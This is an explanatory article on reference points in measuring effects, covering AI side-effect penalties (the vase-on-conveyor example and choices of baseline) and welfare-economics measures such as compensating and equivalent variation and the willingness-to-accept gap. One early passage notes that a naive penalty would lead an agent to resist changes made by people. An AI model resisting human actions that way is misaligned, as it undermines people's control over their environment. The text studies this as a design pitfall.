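# Reference-point dependence in measuring an AI system's effect on the world

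## What it means to measure an effect against a reference point

A measured effect is reference-point dependent when its size, and sometimes its sign, varies with the situation the outcome is compared with. Measuring how much an AI system changed the world therefore requires choosing a reference point, which could be the world before the system acted, the world as it would have gone without the system, or some other course of events. Welfare economists have studied this problem since the 1930s, when they were looking for a sum of money that would express how a change in prices affects a person. AI safety researchers encountered it again in the 2010s, while trying to keep artificial agents from doing damage that nobody had thought to forbid.

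*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulated room in which a vase on a conveyor belt will break if it reaches the end. An AI agent earns a reward for taking the vase off the belt, and does so. How much the agent changed depends on the reference point. If the room is compared with how it was before the agent acted, only the vase's position has changed, since the vase was whole then too. But the vase would have broken if the agent had stood still, so relative to that outcome, the agent prevented the vase from breaking.

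### State, policy, baseline, deviation

A *state* is a description of everything in the model at one moment, including where the agent is, where the vase is, and whether the vase is whole. A *course of events* (a "trajectory" in technical papers) is a sequence of states. A *policy* is a rule for what an agent, or a government, does in each situation. "Lift the vase off, then stay put" and "always stand still" are both policies. Following a policy from a given state produces a course of events or, if chance plays a part, a range of possible courses, each with a probability.

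A *counterfactual* is what would have happened had the agent acted otherwise. Nobody can observe it, so it has to be inferred from a model of how belts and vases behave. This is why Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, say that an AI judging its own impact needs a prediction model as well as a default world and a measure of impact.

Their default world is the *baseline*, or reference point: the situation with which one compares the outcome. The *deviation measure* is the formula that turns the gap between outcome and baseline into a number. Krakovna and colleagues put the two together in an *impact penalty*, an amount they subtract from the agent's reward. After each action the agent receives

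$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $s$ the actual state, $s'$ the baseline state and $d$ the deviation measure. The factor $\beta$ sets how heavily side effects weigh against the task. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) covers the same three settings (its name for $\beta$ is regularization strength) and describes each of them as hard to choose in practice.

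The choice of baseline is separate from the choice of deviation measure. Suppose a room has no broken vases, and an agent saves a vase that would have broken if the agent had done nothing. If the deviation measure is the absolute difference in the number of broken vases, the agent's effect is 0 compared with the earlier state and 1 compared with the no-action path, so under the second baseline the agent is penalized for saving the vase. If the measure counts only additional breakages, the penalty is 0 under both baselines. Krakovna and colleagues discuss both types of measure. One counts only losses in the states the agent could still reach, while another counts both gains and losses in what the agent could achieve.

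Measuring an effect also requires choosing which differences to count. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, point out that every action or inaction physically alters the whole future, but that it hardly matters if the US president's atoms end up slightly to the left. They propose describing the world by millions or billions of large-scale variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and comparing only those. Naiff and Goel relay an argument against weighting changes by their physical size. An AI might calculate that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing all humans would register as trivial compared with that much displaced mass. According to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a survey of open research problems, the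 representation and the distance metric could also determine whether a spinning fan counts as a constant environment or a constantly changing one.

### Three choices behind one number

A reported effect depends on the choice of status quo, counterfactual path and, where several things changed, order. People tend to conflate these choices, partly because the status quo and the counterfactual coincide in simple settings. In a room where nothing moves unless the agent moves it, the state beforehand is also the state that would have occurred without the agent. If the room has a running conveyor belt, the two states differ because objects on the belt move even when the agent does nothing.

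The *status quo* is the situation before the action began, so someone has to choose which earlier moment to use. Suppose a worker takes the vase from a shelf at 9:00 and puts it on the belt, and the agent lifts it off at 9:05. At 9:04 the vase is moving toward the edge. At 8:55 it is safe on the shelf, and compared with that, the worker and the agent have together changed little. The choice of moment matters more if the agent did both. If we start at 9:04, the vase would break if the agent did nothing, so the agent gets credit for rescuing a vase it had put in danger. It gets no such credit if we start at 8:55, because the vase was still safe then.

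Even with the starting point fixed, we still have to choose which course of events to compare with. Armstrong and Levinstein use the world in which nobody ever succeeds in turning the AI on. They add in a footnote that people in that world would likely try to turn it on again, so the comparison world may not stay free of the AI for long. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests comparing with a robot that stands in place without moving its motors, but notes that if the robot is carrying a heavy box, stopping suddenly may be far from passive. In the conveyor belt example, the answer can depend on what someone else would have done. If a colleague at the far end would have caught the vase, the agent didn't save it by intervening.

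When there is more than one change, the order in which we count them matters. Suppose the agent lifts the vase off the belt and a worker also slides a cushion under the end of the belt, and either would have been enough to save the vase. If neither had acted, one vase would have broken. If we count the agent's action first, it saved one vase and the cushion saved none, and counting the cushion first reverses the credit. The total is one vase in either order, but in economics even the total can depend on the order. *Consumer surplus* (Ekelund and Hébert, 1985), a history of the subject, reports that the classic money measure of a consumer's gain has no unique value when several prices change at once. It depends on the order in which the prices are assumed to change, even when the starting and final prices are the same. Ekelund and Hébert credit Harold Hotelling with noticing this *path dependence*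 in 1938.

### Putting a figure on well-being

Broken vases are easy to count, but the effect of a change on a person is harder to express, and economists needed new concepts to state the question exactly. They start with *preferences*: given two baskets of goods, a person prefers one or is *indifferent*, meaning that either would do as well. *Utility* is a set of numbers that records this ranking, with a higher number for a basket the person likes better. Only the order matters, so numbering three baskets 1, 2, 3 describes the same preferences as numbering them 1, 50, 51. In *Value and Capital*, Hicks (1939) rebuilt the theory of consumer demand using only a map of indifferent combinations, because he held that measurable utility was not necessary to explain what happens in markets. Baumol (1972) writes in *John R. Hicks' Contribution to Economics* that the utility function merely has to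 provide a ranking.

The drawback is that we then can't say how much better off someone is in units of utility. We can say it in money instead. The *expenditure function*, $e(p,u)$, is the least money a person needs to reach well-being level $u$ at prices $p$. Suppose someone finds tea and coffee interchangeable, and we label their well-being by the number of cups they have. When tea costs 2 a cup and coffee costs 3, the least they can spend on ten cups is 20. If tea goes up to 4, they switch to coffee and spend 30.

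The reference point in this function is the set of prices, which someone has to choose. Going from ten cups to twelve is worth 4 at the first set of prices and 6 at the second, even though the person's tastes and the two levels of well-being are the same in both calculations. Of Hicks's two best-known measures of the effect of a price change, the compensating variation uses the new prices and the equivalent variation uses the old ones.

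### Where the problem came up

The French engineer Jules Dupuit proposed a money measure of consumers' gains in 1844. Marshall, in *Principles of Economics* (1890), named it consumer's surplus and defined it as what a person would pay for a thing rather than go without it, less what the person does pay. His example is a man who would buy one pound of tea a year at 20 shillings, a second at 14, and so on down to a seventh at 2. At a price of 2 shillings he pays 14 shillings for seven pounds that are worth at least 59 to him, a surplus of at least 45. The baseline is a world in which he cannot buy tea at any price. This sum assumes that each shilling is equally valuable to the buyer, however much he has already spent, and Marshall thought the resulting error too small to matter in most practical problems. Hicks's compensating variation does not need that assumption. According to Ekelund and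 Hébert, Hicks first took it to be the same as Marshall's surplus, Henderson objected in 1941 that it was not and that there were four possible measures, and Hicks conceded the point in 1943 and added the equivalent variations.

In AI, the problem arose when researchers tried to penalise side effects. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* considers penalising an agent for the distance between the present state and the initial one, but rejects the idea as very naive because the agent would also resist changes from every other source, including people's actions. Armstrong and Levinstein give the AI the goal $U = u - \mu R$, where $u$ is the task, $R$ the impact and $\mu$ a weight. To make the comparison well defined, they imagine the switch-on signal travelling along a wire through an unstable gas, with a tiny chance that it never arrives. $R$ measures how much the world where the signal arrives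 differs from the world where it doesn't. Krakovna and colleagues separate the baseline from the deviation measure and trace different kinds of bad behaviour to each. They compare three baselines: the starting state, the world as it would be if the agent had never acted, and the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

No paper appears to apply Hicks's measures directly to the side effects of AI agents, so the likeness between the two literatures is an analogy. It is limited because a deviation measure of the kind above compares states of the world, or what an agent could do from them, and need not involve anyone's well-being, whereas Hicks's sums of money measure only changes in well-being.

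### Impact and performance

An impact penalty uses a baseline to restrain an agent. One can also use a baseline to judge whether the agent did well or badly by the preferences of the people who deployed it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) distinguish these two uses in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, and the belt example shows why. If no agent had acted, one vase would have broken. Suppose one agent lifts that vase off the belt, so that none breaks, while another lets it fall and also smashes a vase that was safe on a shelf. Measured by the absolute difference in broken vases, both agents have an impact of 1. But for anyone who likes vases, the first agent did better than no agent at all and the second did worse.

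For judging performance Marklund and colleagues use two reference values. *Baseline value*, $V^{\emptyset}$, is the expected value, by the designer's preferences, of what happens if nobody deploys the agent; anything lower is detrimental. They prefer it to the usual yardstick, the best achievable result, because an agent can fall short of the best and still do good. But a robot that knocks over a vase is already below baseline value, and nobody would call that a catastrophe. So they add *orthogonal value*, $V^{\perp}$, the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, for example one in which each state comes up at random. Worst-case value would not serve, in their view, since it describes a malicious agent, and the fear is of an indifferent one. Performance $V$ then counts as $\eta$-catastrophic, for $\eta$ between 0 and 1, if

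$$V \leq \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}.$$

The worked example is a grid of 48 by 48 squares. People have already moved the state close to a good square and, without the agent, would gradually move it closer. The orthogonal value is 0 and the baseline value is about 7.8, so an agent is 0.5-catastrophic if it achieves a value of 3.9 or less.

The 7.8 has two parts. About 4.1 is what the state at the moment of deployment would be worth if it never changed, and about 3.7 comes from the improvements people would go on to make by themselves. An agent that achieves 6 would therefore add 1.9 compared with a frozen status quo, but reduce value by 1.8 compared with what would have happened without it.

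## Pricing a change from the old situation or from the new one

Suppose an AI service makes a good cheaper and nothing else changes. The status quo is then also what would have happened without the service, so the baseline is easy to choose. But a household's gain still has two different money values, one at the old prices and one at the new.

Let $p_0$ and $u_0$ be the prices and the household's well-being before the change, and $p_1$ and $u_1$ the same things after it. With $e(p,u)$ again the least money that buys well-being $u$ at prices $p$, Hicks's two measures are

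$$CV = e(p_1,u_1) - e(p_1,u_0)$$

$$EV = e(p_0,u_1) - e(p_0,u_0).$$

The *compensating variation* (CV) is the amount of money someone could take from the household after the change and leave it exactly as well off as before. The household would be shopping at the new prices, so the formula uses those. The *equivalent variation* (EV) is the amount of money the household would need, if the change never happened, to become as well off as the change would have made it. The household would spend that money at the old prices. Both measures are positive when the change is an improvement.

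For an improvement, the compensating variation (CV) is the most the household would pay to get the change, and the equivalent variation (EV) is the least it would accept to go without it. For a change that makes the household worse off, both numbers are negative. The size of the CV is then the least the household would accept as compensation for the change, and the size of the EV is the most it would pay to prevent it.

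### A household and a price cut

The following household is an illustration. It has an income of 100, it buys two goods that each cost 1, and its utility is

$$u = (x_1 - 40)\,x_2$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the quantities of the two goods. The first 40 units of good 1 are a necessity, and only units beyond those add to utility. A household with these preferences sets aside the money for the 40 units and splits the rest equally between the two goods. It therefore buys 70 units of good 1 and 30 of good 2, and its utility is 30 × 30 = 900. Its expenditure function is

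$$e(p,u) = 40p_1 + 2\sqrt{u\,p_1 p_2}.$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the prices of good 1 and good 2. The first term is the cost of the necessity, and the second is the lowest cost of reaching $u$ with what the household buys beyond it.

Plan A is an AI service that halves the price of good 1. The necessity now costs 20, which leaves 80, and the household spends 40 of that on each good. It ends up with 120 units of good 1 and 40 of good 2, so utility rises to 80 × 40 = 3200.

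At the new prices, the household needs only 20 + 2√450 = 62.4 to get back to a utility of 900. It has 100, so the CV is 100 − 62.4 = 37.6, the amount it could give up. To reach a utility of 3200 at the old prices, it would need 40 + 2√3200 = 153.1, so the EV is 153.1 − 100 = 53.1.

Relabeling well-being, for example by taking the square root of every utility, would change neither figure.

### Where the gap comes from

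The household saves 20 on the 40 necessary units under either measure. The remaining 17.6 of the CV and 33.1 of the EV come from the units it buys beyond those 40. The EV is larger because a better-off household buys more units, so a lower price is worth more to it. At the old prices, the cheapest way to reach a utility of 900 includes 70 units of good 1, while the cheapest way to reach 3200 includes 96.6.

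We can make this exact. Keep the price of good 2 at 1, write $p$ for the price of good 1, and let $h(p,u)$ be the quantity of good 1 in the cheapest basket that gives utility $u$. For this household $h(p,u) = 40 + \sqrt{u/p}$, and

$$CV = \int_{0.5}^{1} h(p,900)\,dp = 37.6, \qquad EV = \int_{0.5}^{1} h(p,3200)\,dp = 53.1.$$

The two integrals cover the same price cut and differ only in how well off the household is while the price falls. The gap between them comes from the *income effect*, the effect of extra income on how much of a good someone buys. For a *normal good*, which people buy more of as they get richer, the EV of a price cut is larger than the CV. For an *inferior good*, such as a cheap staple that people abandon when they can afford something better, the CV is larger. The gap arises even when the household's preferences are consistent and it has no loss aversion, the tendency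 to weigh losses more heavily than gains.

The gap between the CV and the EV can be very large. The CV of a price cut can't exceed the household's income, because a household can't pay more than it has, but there is no such limit on the EV, the compensation it might want for going without the cut. If the service cut the price of good 1 by 99 percent instead of 50, the CV would be 93.6 and the EV 936.

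Lozada (2020), in *Consumer Surplus, the Coase Theorem, and the Lack of a Unique Objectively Efficient Allocation*, gives a milder example. A consumer has $2 to spend on cheese and apples, and the price of cheese falls from $4 a pound to $3. The compensating variation (CV) is 26.8 cents and the equivalent variation (EV) is 30.9 cents. Lozada concludes that the price difference has no unique value, even for a single consumer.

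### Running the change backwards

Suppose someone withdraws the AI service and the price of good 1 goes back up. The household now starts at $p_1$ and $u_1$ and ends at $p_0$ and $u_0$, so we swap the subscripts in the definition of the CV:

$$CV_{1\to 0} = e(p_0,u_0) - e(p_0,u_1) = -EV_{0\to 1}.$$

The CV of a move is minus the EV of the return move. The household would pay at most 37.6 to get the service, but once it has the service, it would need 53.1 to compensate for losing it. So an economist who always uses the CV will put a higher figure on ending the service than on starting it, although both changes are between the same two situations.

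This matters when a cost falls between the two figures. Suppose the service costs 45 to provide. If it does not exist yet, the household's 37.6 won't cover the cost, so a planner using the CV would not introduce it. If it already exists, withdrawing it saves 45 but the household would need 53.1 in compensation, so the same planner would keep it. Lozada gets this result with cheese whose production and pollution together cost 29 cents, between the CV and the EV. The price of the cheese depends on who held the right at the start. If the victim of the pollution has a right to clean air, the consumer can't afford to compensate the victim, and the price stays at $4. If the consumer has a right to the $3 price, the victim can't afford to pay the consumer to give it up.

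Glick, Lozada and Bush (2022), in *Why Economists Should Support Populist Antitrust Goals*, apply the same reasoning to monopolies. Suppose that breaking up a monopoly lowers the price but raises the cost of production by an amount between the CV and the EV of the lower price. A regulator who uses the CV would then always favor the existing situation, leaving the monopoly alone but also blocking a merger that would create the same monopoly. A regulator who uses the EV would always favor change, breaking the monopoly up and then letting it form again.

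### Consumer surplus, and the case where all the measures agree

Consumer surplus, the older measure, is the area beside the ordinary demand curve between the two prices, 0.5 and 1. With an income of 100, the household buys $20 + 50/p$ units of good 1 when its price is $p$, so the area is 44.7. This lies between the CV and the EV, and isn't exactly the answer to either question.

Lozada explains the discrepancy by imagining a seller who collects everything the consumer is willing to pay. The consumer buys a quarter of a pound of cheese at $4 a pound, and the seller then offers more at $3 a pound. The consumer stops at a total of 7/24 of a pound, less than the third of a pound the ordinary demand curve predicts. That curve assumes the consumer pays $3 a pound for all the cheese, but this consumer has already paid $4 a pound for part of it and has less money left. The demand curve shifts as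 the seller collects the money, so the area under the original curve overstates what the consumer would pay.

The shift disappears if purchases of the good don't depend on income. That is the case with *quasilinear* preferences, where utility has the form $u = v(x_1) + x_2$. Such a household buys good 1 up to the point where another unit is no longer worth its price, and spends everything else on good 2. If good 2 costs 1 both before and after, then $e(p,u) = u + g(p)$, where $g$ depends only on prices. The $g$ terms cancel in both definitions and leave

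$$CV = EV = u_1 - u_0.$$

For example, a household with $u = 70\ln x_1 + x_2$ and an income of 100 also starts with 70 units of good 1 and 30 of good 2. When the price of good 1 halves, the household buys 140 units of it and still buys 30 of good 2. Its gain is $70\ln 2 \approx 48.5$, whether measured by the CV, the EV or consumer surplus.

Lozada thinks quasilinear preferences are "of no practical interest". The economist Hal Varian had suggested pencils, salt and toothpaste as possible examples, since people with enough money don't buy more pencils when their income rises. But a very poor person with these preferences would spend all their money on pencils before buying anything else, and Lozada doubts that many people do this. Even if we ignore very low incomes, few goods have an income effect of exactly zero.

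### How large the error is

This objection rules out exact agreement, but an economist might need only approximate agreement. Hayashi (2017), in *Is the Approximation Error Large or Small?*, accepts that the simplifying assumption can't hold exactly and asks how large an error it causes. Marshall defended the assumption by arguing that people spend only a small part of their income on any one thing, such as tea, so paying more or less for it hardly changes how much money they have left.

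Robert Willig turned this defense into a formula in *Consumer's Surplus Without Apology* (1976). Let $S$ be the size of the change in consumer surplus, $m$ the household's income and $\eta$ the good's *income elasticity*, the percentage by which purchases rise when income rises by one percent. Willig studied a price rise, and the reversal identity turns the result into one for a price cut:

$$CV \approx S - \frac{\eta S^2}{2m}, \qquad EV \approx S + \frac{\eta S^2}{2m}.$$

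The error in each direction, as a fraction of the surplus, is about $\eta S/2m$. If the elasticity $\eta$ is 1 and the surplus $S$ is 2 percent of income $m$, the error is 1 percent of the surplus. Willig expected the error to be very small in most applications, and often smaller than the errors in estimating the demand curve.

The formula also works well for plan A, where the error is not small. The household's income elasticity for good 1 lies between 0.71 and 0.83, and the surplus is 45 percent of income, so the formula gives an error of between 16 and 19 percent of the surplus. The actual CV is 16 percent below the surplus, and the actual EV is 19 percent above it.

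*Prices and welfare* (Araar and Verme, 2016) compares several measures under price shocks of different sizes, with a focus on poor people and poor countries. Its rule of thumb is that the measures roughly agree for price changes below 10 percent and diverge significantly above that. Our household fits the rule, since a 10 percent fall in the price of good 1 would give a CV of 7.1, a surplus of 7.3 and an EV of 7.5.

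Araar and Verme also find that the gap depends heavily on the share of income people spend on the good, and much less on which model of demand the economist uses. Good 1 takes up 70 percent of our household's budget before plan A and 60 percent after it, which is why the gap is so wide even though the income elasticity is below 1. A household that spent 2 percent of its income on the good would have a much smaller gap.

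The Laspeyres variation multiplies the price cut by the old quantity, which gives 70 × 0.5 = 35, and the Paasche variation multiplies it by the new quantity, which gives 120 × 0.5 = 60. Araar and Verme report that, under standard assumptions about utility, the other measures always fall between these two, with consumer surplus in the middle. For plan A, the values in order are 35, 37.6, 44.7, 53.1 and 60.

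Glick and colleagues argue that economists have taken too much reassurance from Willig's paper. In one case from Willig's own table, the income elasticity is 5 and a price rise causes a loss of surplus worth 15 percent of income. The CV is then 71.6 percent larger than the surplus, and the EV is 26.1 percent smaller. An elasticity of 5 is extreme, so it doesn't show that large gaps are common. Their other objections are harder to set aside. Willig's result is for one person, and it applies to a whole market only if the market behaves like a single consumer, which requires unrealistic assumptions. Even when the gap is narrow, a policy's cost might fall within it.

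A small error in the total can also be a large error in one part of it. When the price of good 1 falls by 10 percent, the household saves 7.0 on the 70 units it was already buying. The rest of its gain comes from buying more of the good. This remainder is 0.08 if we use the CV and 0.27 if we use consumer surplus, more than three times as much. Economists often want this part because it corresponds to the *deadweight loss* of a tax or a monopoly, which is what buyers lose from the higher price beyond what the government or the seller gains. In Lozada's cheese example, the ordinary demand curve overstates the deadweight loss by about 100 percent even when the price change is tiny.

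Consumer surplus can be repaired instead of abandoned. Weitzman proves in *Consumer's Surplus as an Exact Approximation When Prices Are Appropriately Deflated* that the usual surplus formula matches the EV to second order if prices are first adjusted by a suitable index. Willig's correction is a second-order term, so the adjustment removes the main error for small changes. The adjustment doesn't help in choosing between the EV and the CV, because Weitzman's formula approximates only the EV.

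The choice between the compensating variation (CV) and the equivalent variation (EV) depends on the purpose. The CV is the natural figure if someone has to pay for the change out of the gains. The EV is more convenient for comparing several policies, because it values all of them at the same old prices. The CV uses each policy's own new prices, so it can rank two policies wrongly.

### Compensating everyone at once

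A new service affects many households, and some of them may lose. Baqaee and Burstein (2025), in *Aggregate Efficiency with Heterogeneous Agents*, extend the idea behind the CV to a whole economy. They take what everyone consumes in the status quo, $c^0$, and the set $C$ of all the ways of distributing consumption that are feasible after the change. They then ask how far $C$ could shrink, by the same proportion for every good, with everyone still at least as well off as in the status quo. In symbols,

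$$A(c^0,C) = \max\{\phi : \text{some } c \in C/\phi \text{ has } u_h(c_h) \geq u_h(c^0_h) \text{ for every person } h\}.$$

If $A$ is 1.01, the economy could throw away about 1 percent of every good and still leave nobody worse off than before. If $A$ is below 1, the economy would need more resources to compensate everyone.

For our household, let $C$ be everything it can afford after plan A. It needs 62.4 of its budget of 100 to reach its old level of well-being, so $A$ = 100/62.4 = 1.60. It could give up the other 37.6 percent of its budget, which is the CV as a share of income. Like the CV, $A$ combines the new possibilities with the old level of well-being.

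We could also build a ratio from the EV. To match plan A, the household's old budget would have to grow by a factor of 153.1/100 = 1.53. The two measures are much closer as ratios than as sums of money, and the one based on the CV is now larger. For Lozada's cheese buyer, both ratios are 1.155 because that consumer spends the same share of income on cheese whether rich or poor. Some of the disagreement between the CV and the EV therefore comes from expressing the effect as an amount instead of a proportion.

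With more than one person, $A$ depends on whether the winners can compensate the losers. Suppose there is only one good and two people each have 10 units. A change gives one of them 16 and the other 8. If they can share the 24 units freely, each can have 12, and $A$ is 1.2. If no transfers are possible, the second person has only 80 percent of what they had before, and $A$ is 0.8. Baqaee and Burstein prove that $A$ can be found in general by identifying who does worst relative to the status quo in each feasible distribution, then choosing the distribution where this worst result is highest.

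The usual alternative is to add up everyone's CV. Baqaee and Burstein show that the two methods agree under perfect competition if transfers are free and don't affect prices. Otherwise they can differ, and transferring money between people can by itself increase the sum of CVs, because it changes prices.

Baqaee and Burstein apply their measure to the effect of China's growth on the United States. Their model has 40 countries with 30 industries each, and they raise China's productivity until its share of world GDP rises from about 5 percent, its 2008 level, to 18 percent, its 2023 level. They calculate the change in $A$ for the US under four assumptions about what the government can do for the losers. They also compare a version in which workers and capital can move between industries with one in which they can't. The results are in log points, which are close to percentages for small changes.

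| What the US government can do | Workers and capital can't move | Workers and capital can move |
|---|---|---|
| Set a tariff and transfer money freely between people | +0.8 | +1.0 |
| Set a tariff and choose who gets the extra revenue | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| Set a tariff and return the revenue in proportion to past income | −17.9 | +0.8 |
| Nothing | −23.5 | +0.8 |

The same event can count as a small gain or a very large loss, even though the status quo is almost the same in every row. When the government can do nothing and nobody can change industry, the figure is the loss suffered by the worst-hit group, textile and leather workers. When the government can use only tariffs, it has to raise them to pay compensation. Other countries then retaliate, which also uses up resources.

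Baqaee and Burstein present $A$ as a way to study efficiency without judging how a society should divide its resources. $A$ avoids weighing one person's gain against another's loss, but it requires full compensation for everyone, however well off they were to begin with, so the result depends heavily on the status quo. The −23.5 is a correct answer to their question, but it is not the average American's loss.

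Wherever a tariff is available, Baqaee and Burstein assume in the status quo that the US had already set it at the best level for its own consumption before China's growth. They model the US economy of 2008 as having no tariffs, but the US can gain by setting one in their model. If they had used that economy as the status quo, $A$ would have been above 1 even if China had not grown. Because they also assume that other countries would retaliate, the tariff is low (2.3 percent if workers and capital can't move and 1.0 percent if they can), and the status quo stays close to the 2008 data. For any fixed status quo, $A$ ranks all sets of possibilities consistently, but they note that the ranking of two sets may reverse if the status quo changes.

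## Why people value the same change differently as a gain and as a loss

The household in plan A values one price cut at both 37.6 and 53.1, even though it ranks baskets of goods the same way before the AI service arrives, while it runs, and after it closes. Hicks's measures rely on this stable ranking. They need a reference point because someone must choose the prices at which to value the change, but the household's preferences don't have one. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect*, point out that economists draw indifference curves, the lines joining baskets that a person finds equally good, without reference to what the person already owns.

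People's preferences may shift with what they regard as normal. Someone who has never had an AI assistant doesn't miss it. After using one for a year, the same person may feel its absence as a loss and demand far more money to give it up than they would have paid to get it. Such preferences are called *reference-dependent*. Reference dependence is a claim about psychology, whereas the gap between the compensating variation (CV) and the equivalent variation (EV) follows from arithmetic.

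The expenditure function $e(p,u)$ is defined for a person with a single ranking of outcomes. If that ranking changes as the person gets used to a service, the service could even count as an improvement under one ranking but not the other.

### Four questions about one change

*Willingness to pay* (WTP) is the most a person would pay to get something, and *willingness to accept* (WTA) is the least they would take to give it up. In a typical experiment, one person receives a coffee mug and names a selling price, while another without one names a buying price.

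Burton, Chilton and Jones (2000), in *The WTP/WTA Discrepancy*, also ask how much money a person without a mug would accept instead of getting one, and how much a person with a mug would pay to avoid losing it. In Hicks's theory, a person would pay the same amount to get the mug as to keep it, and would accept the same amount to go without it as to give it up. The amount they would pay can still differ from the amount they would accept.

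Plan A fits this pattern. The household would pay 37.6 either to get the service or to keep it, and would accept 53.1 either to go without it or to give it up. The amount depends only on whether the household pays or is paid. If experimenters find that ownership also changes the answers, the income effect can't be the only cause.

### How large the gap is

The most cited survey of the evidence is Horowitz and McConnell's *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies* (1999), published in a journal in 2002. They collected 45 studies containing 208 experiments, on goods as varied as chocolates, movie tickets, hunting licenses, nuclear waste sites and sandwiches contaminated with pathogens. For each experiment they divided the mean willingness to accept (WTA) by the mean willingness to pay (WTP). The average ratio was 7.17 and the median was 2.60, so a minority of very high ratios pulls up the average. They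 dropped the highest ratio, 2,858 in the first round of a salmonella study, because it was 25 times larger than the next.

| Type of good | Average ratio of WTA to WTP | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Public or non-market goods | 10.41 | 46 |
| Health and safety | 10.06 | 32 |
| Ordinary private goods | 2.92 | 59 |
| Lotteries | 2.10 | 25 |
| Getting something sooner or later | 1.95 | 39 |

People demand more money to give up a good than they would pay to get it, and this gap is wider for goods that are less like those sold in shops. The true gap for safety may be wider than measured, because some people refuse to give up safety for any sum. Horowitz and McConnell left out one safety survey in which 81 percent of respondents said they would never accept the trade.

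They also apply the ratio to land policy. With a ratio of about 7, roughly seven times as much land would escape development if the public held the development rights as if the public had to buy them from landowners. With the median ratio, it would be less than three times as much.

*A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity* (Tuncel and Hammitt, 2014) confirms that the gap is smaller for ordinary private goods than for public ones, and that hypothetical questions and weak methods don't fully explain it. The gap is also smaller in more recent studies, and changes in study methods explain only part of the decline.

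### Goods that money can't replace

Michael Hanemann argued in 1991 that large gaps are compatible with Hicks's theory. Randall and Stoll had shown in 1980 that the gap is only a few percent if the WTP is a small part of the person's income and the value they put on the good rises little with income. Hanemann showed that the rate at which this value rises with income equals the good's income elasticity divided by its *elasticity of substitution*, a measure of how easily other goods can take its place. If there are no good substitutes, the elasticity of substitution is low and the gap can be very large.

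Suppose a person with an income of 100 would pay 40 for cleaner air. If other goods are a perfect substitute for clean air, the person would also accept 40 to go without it. With an income elasticity of 1 and an elasticity of substitution of 1, they would want 66.7. An elasticity of substitution of one half corresponds to a utility such as $u = -1/m - 1/q$, where $m$ is the money left for everything else and $q$ is the quality of the air. The most the person would pay, $w$, and the least they would accept, $a$, then satisfy

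$$\frac{1}{100-w}-\frac{1}{100}=\frac{1}{100}-\frac{1}{100+a}.$$

If $w$ is 40, $a$ is 200. If $w$ is 50, no amount of money is enough, since even unlimited spending on other things would not make up for the dirty air. The person has stable preferences and no aversion to losses.

This fits the high ratios for public goods and safety. Shogren, Shin and colleagues tested the idea experimentally in *Resolving Differences in Willingness to Pay and Willingness To Accept* (1994). Horowitz and McConnell list them among the few researchers who report smaller ratios for goods with close substitutes.

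But Hanemann's result does little to explain the gap for mugs. If the person in the example would pay 1 percent of their income, so that $w$ is 1, then $a$ is only 1.02. A mug costs much less than 1 percent of most people's incomes, and shops sell plenty of similar mugs. The gap for lotteries is even harder to explain this way, because the prize is money and other money is a perfect substitute for it, yet the average ratio is 2.10.

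### Losses that weigh more than gains

Economists most often explain the gap by loss aversion. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced it in 1979 as part of a theory of choice under risk, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. In 1991 they extended it to choices without risk, such as whether to sell a mug. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, show how it produces the gap. Let $G$ be the value of gaining a mug, and let losses count $\lambda$ times as much as gains. For small sums, where each dollar is worth about the same, a buyer gains the mug and loses money, so the most they would pay satisfies $G - \lambda \cdot WTP = 0$. A seller gains money and loses the mug, so the least they would accept satisfies $WTA - \lambda G = 0$. This gives

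$$WTP = \frac{G}{\lambda}, \qquad WTA = \lambda G.$$

If losses count $\lambda$ times as much as gains, the ratio of willingness to accept (WTA) to willingness to pay (WTP) is $\lambda^2$. For example, if a mug is worth 6 and losses count double, a buyer would pay 3 and a seller would want 12. A person choosing between gaining the mug and gaining money would treat 6 as equal to the mug. So would a person choosing between losing the mug and losing money, because $\lambda$ then applies to both sides and cancels out.

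| Question | Has it already? | Plan A household | Loss-averse person and a mug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most they would pay to get it | No | 37.6 | 3 |
| Most they would pay to keep it | Yes | 37.6 | 6 |
| Least they would accept to go without it | No | 53.1 | 6 |
| Least they would accept to give it up | Yes | 53.1 | 12 |

The extra questions separate the two theories because ownership makes no difference to the household in plan A but doubles both of the loss-averse person's answers.

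Bateman, Munro and colleagues (1997) ran such a test in *A Test of the Theory of Reference-Dependent Preferences*. They asked people to trade money against two ordinary consumer products in eight ways, varying the reference point and whether people answered in money or in units of the good. Participants had an incentive to answer truthfully, and the design controlled for income and substitution effects. The results broadly confirmed the differences that loss aversion predicts, which Hanemann's argument can't explain.

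Chapman and colleagues looked for the same link in individuals. If loss aversion causes the gap, the people with the widest gaps should be the most reluctant to accept gambles that could lose them money. They surveyed about 4,000 American adults, with real money at stake, and asked for buying and selling prices for two lottery tickets. They used lotteries so that both the gap and the loss aversion would concern money, since a person might be loss-averse about mugs but not about cash. The gap appeared in every sample and subgroup, but it was almost uncorrelated with any of their three measures of loss aversion.

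Chapman and colleagues also found that willingness to accept (WTA) and willingness to pay (WTP) are barely related. This is hard to reconcile with any theory in which both prices reflect how much a person likes the good, since someone who likes it more should name a higher price both as a buyer and as a seller. They think one theory fits better, in which people are unsure what a thing is worth to them and act cautiously. Someone who thinks a ticket is worth between $4 and $8 would refuse to sell it for less than $8 or pay more than $4 for it.

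Other researchers have found the correlation that was missing. One group found it among students, and another found it in a German sample of non-students, using a physical object instead of a lottery ticket. Bateman and colleagues' result also concerns consumer goods, so loss aversion may explain more of the gap for mugs than for lotteries.

### Is the gap produced by the experiment?

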